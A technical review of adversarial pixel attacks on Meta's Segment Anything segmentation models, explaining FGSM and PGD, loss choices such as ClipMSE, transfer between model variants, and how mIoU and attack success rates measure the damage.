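# Adversarial attacks on the Segment Anything models: damage to segmentation and transfer between models

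## How the Segment Anything models work and what an attack changes

Image segmentation is the task of marking which pixels of a picture belong to which object. The Segment Anything Model, or SAM, is a neural network for this task that Meta released in April 2023. A user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and SAM returns a mask, which marks each pixel as either part of the object or background. The mask does not include the object's name. Mintun, Ravi, Kirillov and colleagues (2023) called the click or box a prompt and the task promptable segmentation in *Segment Anything*, and trained the model on 11 million images with 1.1 billion masks. Developers have since used SAM for many tasks, including medical scan analysis, crack detection in buildings and photo editing.

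An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels of an image, computed to make a model fail. The altered photograph looks like the original to a person, but when a user clicks on a dog in it, SAM may select only a small part of the dog, or nothing. Earlier research had found this weakness in image classifiers, networks that assign one label to a whole picture. In May 2023, about a month after SAM's release, *Attack-SAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that SAM has it too. SAM now exists in many sizes and versions, so it also matters whether a perturbation computed on one of them damages the others.

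### From image to mask

SAM has three parts: an image encoder, a prompt encoder and a mask decoder. Lu, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, write the whole model in one line:

$$M = g\big(f(I),\,h(P)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder applied to the image $I$, $h$ is the prompt encoder applied to the prompt $P$, and $g$ is the mask decoder, which outputs the mask $M$. Only $g$ combines information from the image and the prompt.

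SAM first rescales an image and pads the shorter side to make a square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The image encoder is a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that cuts the picture into patches and relates the patches to one another. It outputs an image embedding, a grid of 64 by 64 positions with 256 numbers at each. SAM runs the encoder once per image, before it receives any prompt. Each prompt then takes about 50 milliseconds in a web browser without a graphics card, because the mask decoder needs less than 1% of the encoder's computation.

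When the user clicks on the shirt, the prompt encoder turns the click into a vector of 256 numbers, the sum of a code for the location and a learned vector for "foreground". Users can also place background points to exclude something. A box becomes two such vectors, one for its top-left corner and one for its bottom-right. SAM also accepts a rough mask as a prompt, and Mintun and colleagues tried text prompts as a proof of concept.

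The mask decoder then combines the image embedding with the prompt vectors. In each of its two layers, information flows from the embedding to the prompt vectors and back. The decoder then enlarges the embedding fourfold in each direction and computes one number for every position. Scaled to full size, these numbers give one output $y_{ij}$ per pixel, and pixel $(i,j)$ belongs to the mask if $y_{ij} > 0$. Zhang and colleagues note that background pixels often have values around −10. To delete a mask, an attacker has to push the positive outputs below zero, but the final mask is the same whether they end at −0.1 or −10.

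A click on a shirt is ambiguous, since the user may mean the shirt or the man wearing it. SAM therefore returns three candidate masks, which often correspond to a whole, a part and a subpart. It also gives each mask a quality score that estimates how well the mask fits its object. Evaluations usually keep the mask with the highest score, so a perturbation could in principle also do harm by changing which mask scores highest, without damaging any of the masks.

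SAM can also segment a whole image without a user's prompts. Software places a grid of points over the image, typically 32 by 32, prompts the model with each point, and filters out weak and duplicate masks. All 1,024 prompts use the same image embedding.

*Segment (Almost) Nothing* (Croce and Hein, 2023) exploits that shared embedding. The image encoder does not use the prompt, so an attacker who distorts the embedding badly enough spoils the masks even for clicks and boxes that were not used in the attack. Other attacks work through the entire model, including the decoder, and target the mask for a particular prompt. Both kinds of attack change only the image's pixels, not the model's weights or the user's prompt.

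### The family of models

Nearly all of SAM's parameters are in the image encoder. In the largest version, SAM-H, the encoder has 632 million parameters and the decoder has 3.87 million, according to *EfficientSAM* (2023). Developers who want a faster SAM therefore tend to replace the encoder. In *On Efficient Variants of Segment Anything Model*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) timed SAM-H and MobileSAM on one image with one box, using a single consumer graphics card. SAM-H took 461 milliseconds and MobileSAM took 30. The parameter counts in the table come from their comparison, and a dash marks a model that it doesn't include.

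| Model | Year | Image encoder | Parameters (millions) | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-B | 2023 | ViT-B | 94 | points, boxes, masks |
| SAM-L | 2023 | ViT-L | 312 | points, boxes, masks |
| SAM-H | 2023 | ViT-H | 641 | points, boxes, masks |
| MobileSAM | 2023 | TinyViT | 10 | points, boxes, masks |
| FastSAM | 2023 | YOLOv8-Seg (convolutional) | 68 | points, boxes, text |
| EfficientSAM | 2023 | ViT-Tiny or ViT-Small | 10 or 26 | points, boxes |
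| HQ-SAM | 2023 | ViT, as in SAM | – | points, boxes, masks |
| SAM 2 | 2024 | Hiera (a hierarchical ViT) | 81 (size B+) | points, boxes, masks |
| SAM 3 | 2025 | Perception Encoder | – | noun phrases, image exemplars, points, boxes, masks |

Counts vary a little between publications. For the three original sizes, 91, 308 and 636 million are also common figures.

Some of these models are closely related. MobileSAM's small encoder was trained to imitate the output of SAM-H's encoder, as *RepViT-SAM* (2023) describes, and it passes its embedding to a decoder of the original design. EfficientSAM was also trained with features from SAM-H's encoder as a target. FastSAM instead segments every object in the picture first, then uses the prompt to choose among the results. If a perturbation works by distorting features that related encoders share, it should probably transfer from MobileSAM to SAM-H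 more readily than to FastSAM. This is a guess from the architecture, and measurements may well contradict it, because a model can also be fragile for reasons specific to it.

HQ-SAM aims to produce more accurate masks, and SAM 2 adds a memory to follow an object through a video. *MobileSAM2* (Jiang, 2026) compresses SAM 2 into a model for phones.

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) lets the user draw a box either as a visual prompt, which selects one object as in earlier models, or as an exemplar, which requests every object of the same kind. A positive exemplar box around one dog returns all the dogs in the picture. Anyone comparing attacks on SAM 3 with older results for box prompts has to say which kind of box was used.

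### The perturbation and its budget

Write the image as $x$, with every colour value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ of the same size as the image, under two conditions:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]$$

The first expression is the largest absolute change to any single colour value, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. The second condition keeps the result a valid image.

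Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so budgets are written as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each red, green and blue value by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The budget doesn't limit how many values can change, so the attacker can alter all 3.1 million in an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Attacks of this type get much of their strength from being able to change so many values.

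Zhang and colleagues use a default budget of 8/255. Croce and Hein tested budgets from 8/255 down to 1/255, which is a single level of pixel intensity, and describe perturbations of up to 4/255 as invisible in the large majority of cases. Lu and colleagues more carefully call theirs "quasi-imperceptible". Visibility also depends on the picture, since noise that can't be seen in foliage can show in a clear sky.

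Within the budget, the attacker looks for the $\delta$ that does the most harm. "Harm" needs a number, the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which grows as the mask from the perturbed image departs from the mask for the clean one:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{SAM}(x+\delta,P),\ \mathrm{SAM}(x,P)\big)$$

An attack on the encoder has the same form, except that the loss measures the distance between two embeddings and does not involve the prompt $P$.

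### FGSM and PGD

Both attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which the attacker can compute because a neural network is differentiable. The gradient contains one number for each colour value in the image, giving the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that value changes. Developers use the same kind of calculation to adjust a network's weights during training, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

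The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once. It moves every colour value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(x + \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient before each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{[x-\varepsilon,\;x+\varepsilon]}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(t)})\big)\Big)\Big)$$

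The inner clip moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. The outer clip keeps the values between 0 and 1. If the attacker wants to minimize the loss, as with the distance between SAM's outputs and a negative target, the plus sign before $\alpha$ becomes a minus.

With the settings of Zhang and colleagues ($\varepsilon = 8/255$, $\alpha = 2/255$ and ten steps), a pixel's green value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128. If the gradient for that value is +0.0007, its sign is +1, so the step raises the value by two levels, from 120 to 122 (0.4706 to 0.4784 on the scale from 0 to 1). Neither clip changes the result, because 122 is within the permitted range.

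If the sign stays positive, the value reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would raise it to 130, but the inner clip returns it to 128. If the sign turns negative at the sixth step, because all the other pixels have changed and the loss now responds differently, the value drops to 126. For a very bright pixel with an original value of 252, the budget alone would allow 260, but the outer clip limits it to 255.

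PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size, so a pixel with a gradient of 0.07 moves by the same two levels as the one above. Its ten steps of two levels add up to 20, well over the budget of eight, so the attack has enough steps to reverse a pixel's direction along the way. FGSM takes a single step, which would move the example pixel straight to 128 based on a gradient that is accurate only near the starting point. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, PGD accordingly removed much more of the mask than FGSM did.

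Later attacks mostly keep this procedure and change the loss or the step. Croce and Hein run 100 steps of APGD, a variant that adapts its step size to the progress of the loss. They call this a small effort because attacks on other models often take thousands of iterations. Each step on SAM requires a forward and a backward pass through its large image encoder, so an attacker can save money by computing perturbations on a small model, if those perturbations also work on a large one.

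### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute a gradient. In a white-box attack he has them, because the source model, on which he computes the perturbation, is the same as the victim model, on which he uses the perturbed image. This is more realistic for SAM than for most commercial systems, because Meta published the original under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and anyone can download the weights that a company may have built into its product. An outsider may not know which version the company chose, or whether it trained the model further on its own data. He then computes the perturbation on a version he does have, in the hope that it also works on the company's model. This is called a transfer attack, and papers on SAM often call it the black-box setting.

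The prompt is a separate unknown, and all four combinations of known and unknown are possible.

Zhang and colleagues began with the easiest setting for the attacker, who knows both the model and the prompt. They picked a random point, computed the perturbation for it on SAM, and tested SAM with the same point. This test shows how badly SAM can fail, but reveals little about what happens when a user clicks elsewhere. They then tested other points on the same perturbed images, so that the attacker knew the model but not the prompt. Masks at the new points were worse than on the clean image, but many were still valid until the researchers computed the perturbation for hundreds of points together. Croce and Hein also assume that the attacker knows the model but not the prompt. They attack the image embedding, so they don't have to choose points.

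The reverse case, a known prompt and an unknown model, gets less attention but is realistic where SAM is one stage in an automatic pipeline. Mintun and colleagues, for instance, passed boxes drawn by an object detector to SAM. An attacker can often guess roughly where a detector will put its box but may not know which SAM model receives it.

Lu and colleagues address the hardest case, in which the attacker knows neither the model nor the prompt. Their goal is a perturbation that lowers the average overlap between the clean and attacked masks across models and prompts, and they test perturbations made with SAM-B on SAM-L, SAM-H and FastSAM. In *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024), the attacker marks out a region of the image and tries to spoil segmentation within it, wherever the user clicks, in both white-box and black-box settings.

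Zhang and colleagues use "transfer" for both a change of prompt and a change of model. It is better to distinguish them, because a perturbation can stay effective for every new click on SAM-B and still have very little effect on SAM-H.

### Two reasons to attack a segmentation model

One motive, a hostile one, is to hide an object from a system that relies on the mask. If SAM outlines a tumour or a crack in a bridge for later analysis, an empty mask leaves nothing to analyse. Zhang and colleagues and Croce and Hein both justify their work by this kind of risk, in general terms. These attacks alter a digital image, so anyone who wants to hide something from a live camera must also find a way to intercept the image before it reaches the model.

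The other motive is protective, and the attacker is the owner of the image. Lu and colleagues argue that SAM lets anyone cut a figure out of an artwork or advertisement with one click, and that a clean cut-out makes it easier to create a misleading montage. They propose giving images "the right to be unsegmented" by having the owner add the perturbation before publication, so that a copier's tool returns a useless mask.

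Song, Luo and Wan (2025), in *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery*, use a perturbation to protect images against forgery. The image's owner computes a perturbation that drives SAM's output towards one constant value at every pixel, so SAM finds no object in the image. If a forger later pastes something in, the edit breaks the perturbation at that spot, and the altered region stands out because SAM's output there departs from the constant.

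These purposes make very different demands on the attack. In the scheme of Song and colleagues, the person who checks the image wants the perturbation to work and can run the same version of SAM as the owner, so a white-box attack is enough. An owner who wants to prevent cut-outs has a much harder task, because he cannot revise the perturbation after publishing the image, while a copier can try another prompt, a larger model, or a model released years later. A perturbation that doesn't transfer to other models is therefore nearly useless to him, however well it works on the model he used to compute it.

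## How mean intersection over union measures the damage

An attack on SAM can shrink a mask, move it, enlarge it or delete it. Researchers need one number that covers all of these cases, and most papers on SAM use intersection over union (IoU). It compares the mask from the perturbed image, $A$, with a reference mask, $R$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,R)=\frac{|A\cap R|}{|A\cup R|}$$

The numerator is the number of pixels in both masks, and the denominator is the number in at least one. Identical masks score 1, and masks with no pixels in common score 0. Papers write scores as decimals or percentages, such as 0.40 or 40%.

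Pixels outside both masks don't count toward IoU. A 10,000-pixel object fills about 1% of a 1,024 by 1,024 image, so a model that returns an empty mask still labels about 99% of the pixels correctly, but its IoU is 0.

Suppose that SAM's mask for the clean image has 10,000 pixels, and take it as the reference. Four attacks could end like this:

| Mask under attack | Intersection | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
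| Shrunk to 4,000 pixels inside the clean mask | 4,000 | 10,000 | 0.40 |
| Same size, but half of it displaced | 5,000 | 15,000 | 0.33 |
| Swollen to 40,000 pixels around the clean mask | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.25 |
| Empty | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |

Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the average over all $N$ masks in a test:

$$\mathrm{mIoU}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{IoU}(A_i,R_i)$$

The mean IoU of the four masks above is about 0.25, the same as the IoU of the swollen mask alone. Mean IoU measures the amount of damage but not the kind. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the mask disappears or loses most of its area. The swollen mask does neither, yet its IoU is lower than that of the shrunken mask. Determining whether an attack hides objects also requires looking at the area of the masks.

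The same shift also lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. If a square mask of 100 by 100 pixels slides sideways by 5 pixels, its IoU with the original mask is still 0.90, but for a 10 by 10 square it drops to 0.33. Scores therefore depend on how many small objects a test contains. Croce and Hein leave out masks of fewer than 900 pixels.

### Three reference masks

Zhang and colleagues use SAM's own mask for the clean image as the reference. Without a perturbation the two masks are identical, so every model scores exactly 1 before the attack, and any drop afterwards comes from the perturbation. The drawback is that the score also falls when the attack improves the mask, for example by moving it from the wrong object to the right one.

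Other researchers compare SAM's masks with the annotations in a dataset. Croce and Hein use ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects, on which SAM-H scores 59.86% before any attack. *DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports SAM's scores before any attack on four datasets. With point prompts, the scores range from 50.70% on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, to 77.21% on SA-1B, the dataset Meta built to train SAM. With box prompts, they range from 64.60% to 89.41%.

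Much of the gap below 100% comes from ambiguous clicks. When Mintun and colleagues tested how well SAM segments people, one random point gave an mIoU of about 54% and three points gave about 90%. On clothing, a single point gave 76% to 81%. This makes sense if a click on a person usually lands on a garment and SAM outlines the garment. Even a careful human wouldn't reach 100%, since two annotators agreed at only 85% to 91% IoU in earlier research that they cite.

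A version of SAM made all of the masks in SA-1B automatically, so scoring SAM on this dataset compares it with the output of a closely related model. This probably helps to explain the high clean scores there. The masks are still good. Professional annotators corrected about 50,000 of them, and 94% of the originals had an IoU above 90% with the corrected version. Lu and colleagues take their reference masks from SA-1B, although they define the aim of their attack as low overlap with the model's own clean mask.

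The remaining option is to compare SAM's output with a mask the attacker has chosen. In *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023) try to make SAM return the mask it would return for the same prompt in a different image. Here a higher mIoU means a stronger attack, so their 75.71% in the white-box setting is a success.

One attacked mask can get three very different scores, depending on which mask it is compared with. Say a user clicks on a man who covers 10,000 pixels, and SAM returns only his shirt, which covers 4,000. After the attack, the mask has 2,000 pixels, all within the shirt. The attacker wanted those 2,000 pixels and 500 more on the man's arm.

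| Reference mask | IoU before the attack | IoU after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SAM's own clean mask (the shirt) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Annotation (the man) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Attacker's chosen mask | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Published scores for the same attack can also measure different things. PATA++, the final version of the attack by Zheng and colleagues, scores 30.92% on SAM-L in their own paper and 71.02% in the comparison by Lu and colleagues. Both teams computed the perturbations on SAM-B with a budget of 8/255. Zheng and colleagues measured how closely the masks matched the attacker's choice, while Lu and colleagues measured how much of the annotated masks survived. If both figures are misread as overlap with the correct mask, the attack looks devastating in the first test and weak in the second. The two results are compatible, and both suggest that the attack only partly carries over to SAM-L.

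### Two attacks with the same average

An attack that leaves every mask at an IoU of 0.5 has the same mIoU, 0.5, as one that leaves half of the masks at 1 and reduces the other half to 0. The owner of an artwork who wants to prevent a clean cut-out might accept the first attack, because every mask is badly wrong, but the second gives a copier a perfect cut-out half of the time.

Lu and colleagues therefore report an attack success rate (ASR) at two thresholds. ASR@50 is the share of masks with an IoU below 50%, and ASR@10 is the share below 10%:

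$$\mathrm{ASR@}t=\frac{\text{number of masks with IoU}<t\%}{N}$$

Both rates are 0% for the attack that leaves every mask at an IoU of 0.5, and 50% for the other attack. However, because the rates depend on thresholds, a small change in IoU can change them greatly. Lowering every mask from 0.50 to 0.49 would raise ASR@50 from 0% to 100%, so it's best to read the rates together with the mean.

In the white-box test of UAD, Lu and colleagues' own attack, the mIoU was 51.53%, ASR@50 was 43.89% and ASR@10 was 20.79%. So about a fifth of the masks had an IoU below 10%, another 23% had an IoU between 10% and 50%, and 56% had an IoU of at least 50%. On FastSAM, the mIoU was 28.83%, but only about 10% of the masks had an IoU between 10% and 50%. The mean alone doesn't show that most masks were either nearly destroyed or still largely intact.

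The standard deviation also measures this spread. It is 0 for the attack that leaves every mask at 0.5. For the all-or-nothing attack it is 0.5, the largest value possible for scores between 0 and 1. Lu and colleagues write their white-box result as 51.53 ± 34.00, where 34.00 is the standard deviation across individual scores. The uncertainty of the mean is far smaller because they tested 98,875 masks in 1,000 images. Even if the scores for all the masks in an image rose and fell together, the standard error would be only about one point. Mintun and colleagues use ± for a 95% confidence interval, so readers have to check which one a table shows.

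### Choices that move the score

Croce and Hein keep whichever of SAM's three candidate masks has the highest quality score. Mintun and colleagues also report an "oracle" result, which uses the candidate that best fits the annotation. SAM outperformed RITM, an older interactive segmentation tool, on 16 of 23 datasets with its most confident mask and on all 23 with the oracle mask.

Suppose an attack changes only the ranking, so that the shirt ranks above the man. If the annotation shows the man, the usual score drops to 0.40, while the oracle score doesn't change. The usual score suits an automatic pipeline that always takes the top mask. For a person who can look at all three candidates and pick another, the oracle score is a better measure of the damage.

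The position of the click also matters. Croce and Hein place one point at the pixel farthest from the object's border, where a click is least ambiguous. Lu and colleagues draw five random points for each mask, and some of these will land near an edge or on a small part. They also use boxes from 80% to 120% of the original size, and a box already marks much of the object's location and extent. On clean images, Mintun and colleagues got comparable results for SAM with central and random points, but the position may matter more on perturbed images.

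Finally, researchers can average IoU over masks, images or classes. If one photograph has eight cars, each with an IoU of 0.9, and another has one car at 0.3 and one dog at 0.1, the average over all ten masks is 0.76. If each photograph counts equally, the average is 0.55. If each class counts equally, cars average 0.83 and dogs 0.10, so the overall average is 0.47. All three methods are valid, but in this example averaging by class would make an attack look most damaging.

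Papers don't always make clear what mIoU is averaged over. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an average over predicted masks in the main text and as an average over categories in the appendix. The attack is on SAM 3, which also has other measures, such as cgF1 and mask AP.

### Controls for a transfer score

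A low score on a victim model doesn't prove that an attack transferred to it. The model may have scored low before the attack, or any noise of the same strength might have done as much damage. A convincing test also needs the model's scores on the clean images and on images with random noise of that strength.

The first control is the victim model's clean score, measured on the same images, prompts and reference masks but without the attack. Zhou and colleagues report this score for every victim in their tests on SAM 3 and its relatives. With point prompts on the video dataset DAVIS, their attack lowered SAM 3.1 from 81.59% to 39.13% and the smaller EfficientSAM3 from 51.55% to 30.69%. SAM 3.1 lost about 42 points and EfficientSAM3 about 21, even though EfficientSAM3 scored lower under attack.

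Some papers give only the drop in their text. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025), on attacks against SAM 2, reports a reduction of over 45.79% on DAVIS for one version of its attack. If that means percentage points, a model that started at 80% would fall to about 34%, and one that started at 50% would fall to about 4%. Readers therefore need the starting score in either format. They also need it to work out the relative loss, which can rank the attacked models differently. A fall from 80% to 50% is larger in points than a fall from 40% to 20%, but it is three-eighths of the starting score rather than half.

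Lu and colleagues' main comparison has no clean scores, which makes one of its results hard to interpret. They computed perturbations on SAM-B with seven attacks. The scores on FastSAM were between 28.83% and 38.13%, while no attack brought SAM-B's own score below 51.53%. Every attack therefore appears to have harmed FastSAM, which has a different architecture, more than SAM-B. Lu and colleagues suggest that FastSAM is fragile because its developers trained it on only 2% of SA-1B, but it may also do poorly on these prompts without any attack. If its clean score were 40%, the weakest attack would have lowered it by less than 2 points, and if it were 75%, by about 37. The success rates have the same problem, because a mask with an IoU of 0.40 before the attack already counts towards ASR@50.

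Using the victim's own clean mask as the reference avoids this difficulty, since every model then starts at 1. However, a model with consistently bad masks can then look robust. An annotation is a more informative reference for judging whether a copier will get a usable cut-out, provided the clean score is reported too.

The second control is random noise with the same budget. PGD pushes many colour values to the limit, so a fair comparison should randomly raise or lower each value by the full $\varepsilon$. Noise drawn evenly from the range between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$ is weaker, with a typical size of about $0.58\,\varepsilon$. This control matters most for transfer, because Lu and colleagues suspect that some perturbations act as meaningless noise on models other than the source. Comparing these perturbations with random noise would show whether they do any more harm.

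An invented example shows how the two controls work together:

| Victim | Clean | Random noise | Attack | Loss beyond noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Model B scores lower under attack, but random noise would have caused nearly all of its loss. The attack transferred to model A and hardly at all to model B.

The main results tables of Zhang and colleagues, Croce and Hein, and Lu and colleagues have no row for random noise, but Croce and Hein report something close to it. At a budget of 1/255, a universal perturbation computed on other images lowered SAM's score only from 59.86% to 58.98%, while a perturbation computed for each image lowered it to 16.71%. Changing each colour value by one level is therefore not enough by itself to spoil the masks, and the direction of each change must matter. The comparison doesn't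 show whether the same is true at larger budgets, because the universal perturbation also did severe damage at 8/255.

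## Attacks on the mask for a chosen prompt

The simplest attack on SAM alters an image to remove the mask that SAM returns for one chosen click. Zhang and colleagues chose this as their basic goal in 2023 because SAM's masks have no labels for an attacker to change. The attack is very effective at the chosen click but much less effective when the user clicks elsewhere.

### Pushing the outputs below zero

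To delete a mask, the attacker has to drive SAM's positive outputs $y_{ij}$ below zero. Zhang and colleagues wanted a loss that pushes hardest on the highest outputs and carries them well past zero, so that a slight disturbance can't bring a pixel back. They therefore chose a target of $\tau=-10$, a typical value for background pixels, and started from the mean squared error (MSE), here without the constant that turns the sum into a mean:

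$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MSE}}=\sum_{i,j}\big(y_{ij}-\tau\big)^2$$

The attacker minimizes this loss, which is zero when every output equals −10. The trouble is that an output of −20 suits the attacker perfectly well, yet the loss counts it as an error and pulls it back up. ClipMSE, the loss that Zhang and colleagues settled on, raises any output below −10 to −10 before taking the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ClipMSE}}=\sum_{i,j}\big(\max(y_{ij},\tau)-\tau\big)^2$$

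The steeper the slope of a loss with respect to a pixel's output, the more that pixel influences the attack. Lowering the output helps the attack when the slope is positive, and raising it helps when the slope is negative.

| Output $y_{ij}$ | Slope of MSE | Slope of ClipMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 32 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| −8 | 4 | 4 |
| −20 | −20 | 0 |

Plain MSE pushes an output pixel at −20 up as strongly as it pushes one at 0 down. Each colour value in the image affects many output pixels, so its gradient sums their contributions, and PGD keeps only the sign of the total. Pixels that have already left the mask can therefore cancel out pixels still in it. ClipMSE prevents this because the pixels that have already left have no effect on its gradient.

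Clipping hardly matters for FGSM, which computes the gradient only once, on the clean image. At that point the outputs in the mask are positive and those in the background are often near −10, where both slopes are close to zero. The two losses start to differ only when outputs fall well below −10, and Zhang and colleagues note that a single step rarely pushes them that far. Their results at a budget of 8/255 fit this explanation:

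| Loss | mIoU after FGSM | mIoU after ten PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.487 | 0.164 |
| ClipMSE | 0.481 | 0.049 |

The reference is the mask SAM itself produces for the clean image. Zhang and colleagues don't say which size of SAM they attacked or how many images they averaged over, so the difference of 0.006 between the FGSM scores could be due to chance. The gap after ten steps is much larger.

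### How small the budget can be

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of SAM*, ran the ClipMSE attack on all three sizes of the original model, with 20 PGD steps and budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255. Four of the six researchers had also worked on Attack-SAM, so this is not an independent check, but it fills in the missing details about model size and budget. The scores for SAM-H with point prompts were:

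| Budget | mIoU after FGSM | mIoU after 20 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/255 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0.5/255 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 1/255 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 3/255 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 8/255 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

A change of one level per colour value (1/255) was enough for PGD to destroy most of the mask. SAM-L and SAM-B did no better, scoring 0.09 and 0.15 at that budget. The results below 1/255 show how sensitive the model is, but they matter less in practice because ordinary image files would round away a change of 0.1 levels.

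FGSM gains very little from a larger budget. Raising the budget from 1/255 to 8/255 lowered SAM-H's score under FGSM by only 0.06, while its score under PGD fell from 0.17 almost to zero. At 0.1/255, where FGSM's single gradient is still accurate, the two attacks did about equally well.

### When the user clicks somewhere else

The score at a point that Zhang and colleagues had not attacked depends heavily on how many points they used to compute the perturbation.

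| Points used to compute the perturbation | mIoU at an unseen point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.423 |
| 100 | 0.125 |
| 400 | 0.097 |

The one-point attack also damaged SAM's masks at a point not used in the attack, where overlap with the clean mask fell by more than half, to 0.42. The damage was much greater in the main test, where the attacker knew the click and overlap fell to 0.049.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because SAM draws its mask around the click. A perturbation focused on removing this one mask may do less in other regions. The loss also depends only on the outputs for the chosen click. Suppose a photograph shows a dog on the left and a woman on the right, and the attacker chooses a click on the dog. The woman is already background for that click, so her pixels have low outputs and add little to the loss. Once all the outputs for the click are at or below −10, ClipMSE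 and its gradient are zero. The attack then stops, even if a click on the woman would still return a perfect mask.

The improvement with more points supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Zhang and colleagues don't report how far the unseen points were from the attacked ones, or whether both were on the same object. A mean of 0.42 could come from ruined masks near the attacked point and nearly intact ones farther away, or from moderate damage everywhere. Plotting IoU against distance from the attacked point would help distinguish these cases.

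Using 100 points should add less computation per step than a second run of the encoder, because the points share one image embedding and the decoder is small. The benefit of extra points shrinks quickly, though. The first 99 extra points lowered the score by 0.30, and the next 300 lowered it by only 0.03. Even with 400 points, the score at an unseen click was about twice the score of the one-point attack at its own click. An attacker can instead target a marked region, as in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, or the image embedding, as Croce and Hein do.

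The choice of prompts also matters for SAM 3, which accepts text. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) compares universal perturbations trained with different kinds of prompt and reports two scores under attack for each. Training with a sparse grid of points left scores of 27.94% and 29.93%. A dense grid lowered them by only 1.5 and 0.5 percentage points, while text prompts lowered them to 18.73% and 20.49%.

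Zhou and colleagues, also working on SAM 3, report that attacks tuned to one type of prompt become much weaker when the type changes. Their attack optimizes for points, boxes and text together. Within each type, it finds and concentrates on the prompts that are hardest to attack. This is a sensible response to the shrinking benefit of extra points, since most prompts added at random may already give a ruined mask and so do little to improve the attack.

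### Enlarging and moving masks

The ClipMSE procedure can also enlarge a mask if the attacker replaces −10 with a positive target and ignores outputs that are already above it. Zhang and colleagues got SAM to return an entire picture as one mask in response to a random click.

The attacks also copied a mask to a new position, flipped it, and made SAM respond to a click on a dog with a circle, a square, or the outline of a cow from a different photograph. Moving a mask was harder than copying it, because the attack also had to delete the original. Some results had specks of mask in the wrong place, and when the target was a person's legs instead of the dog, part of the dog remained in the mask.

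These are hand-picked pictures without scores, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they succeed. Zheng and colleagues later measured this kind of attack on 100 random images from SA-1B.

### Attacking SAM's training loss

ClipMSE can only push outputs down. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, used a loss without a preferred direction, the one with which Meta trained SAM:

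$$\mathcal{L}=20\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{dice}}$$

The focal loss scores each pixel separately and gives the most weight to pixels that the model gets wrong or is unsure about. The dice loss measures how well the whole mask overlaps with the annotation. The attacker changes the image to raise the sum of the two losses, which training lowers by changing the model's weights. The sum rises whether the mask misses part of the object or includes part of the background.

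In one of Huang and colleagues' example images, PGD made SAM-H's mask for a point on a train window extend past the window's edges. In another, the same attack left many parts of a building out of the mask, and only this second result helps someone who wants to hide an object.

They compared four attacks. BIM is nearly identical to PGD, except that PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. SegPGD adapts PGD to segmentation models by weighting pixels the model still gets right differently from those it already gets wrong. The test used 11,186 images from SA-1B, with one random click in one random mask per image. The scores below are IoU with the annotated mask. Before the attack, the IoU was 0.911.

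| Budget | FGSM | PGD | BIM | SegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.706 | 0.660 | 0.658 | 0.725 |
| 2/255 | 0.673 | 0.419 | 0.413 | 0.535 |
| 8/255 | 0.651 | 0.235 | 0.226 | 0.347 |

SegPGD did less damage than ordinary PGD in this test, even though it was designed for attacking segmentation models. As in the ClipMSE tests, FGSM did hardly any more damage with a larger perturbation budget.

Huang and colleagues' mIoU figures look much milder because they average the IoU of the object with that of the background. The background makes up most of a typical picture, and its IoU was still 0.98 under PGD at 8/255, which raised the mean to 0.607. Comparing that mean directly with Zhang and colleagues' 0.049 would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two attacks.

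The remaining gap, 0.235 against 0.049, has several possible causes. Huang and colleagues score whichever of SAM's candidate masks fits the annotation best, so one accurate candidate is enough to keep the score high. They also use PGD steps of 1/255 rather than 2/255. Ten such steps can change a pixel by at most 10/255, so with a budget of 8/255 the attack has little room to change direction.

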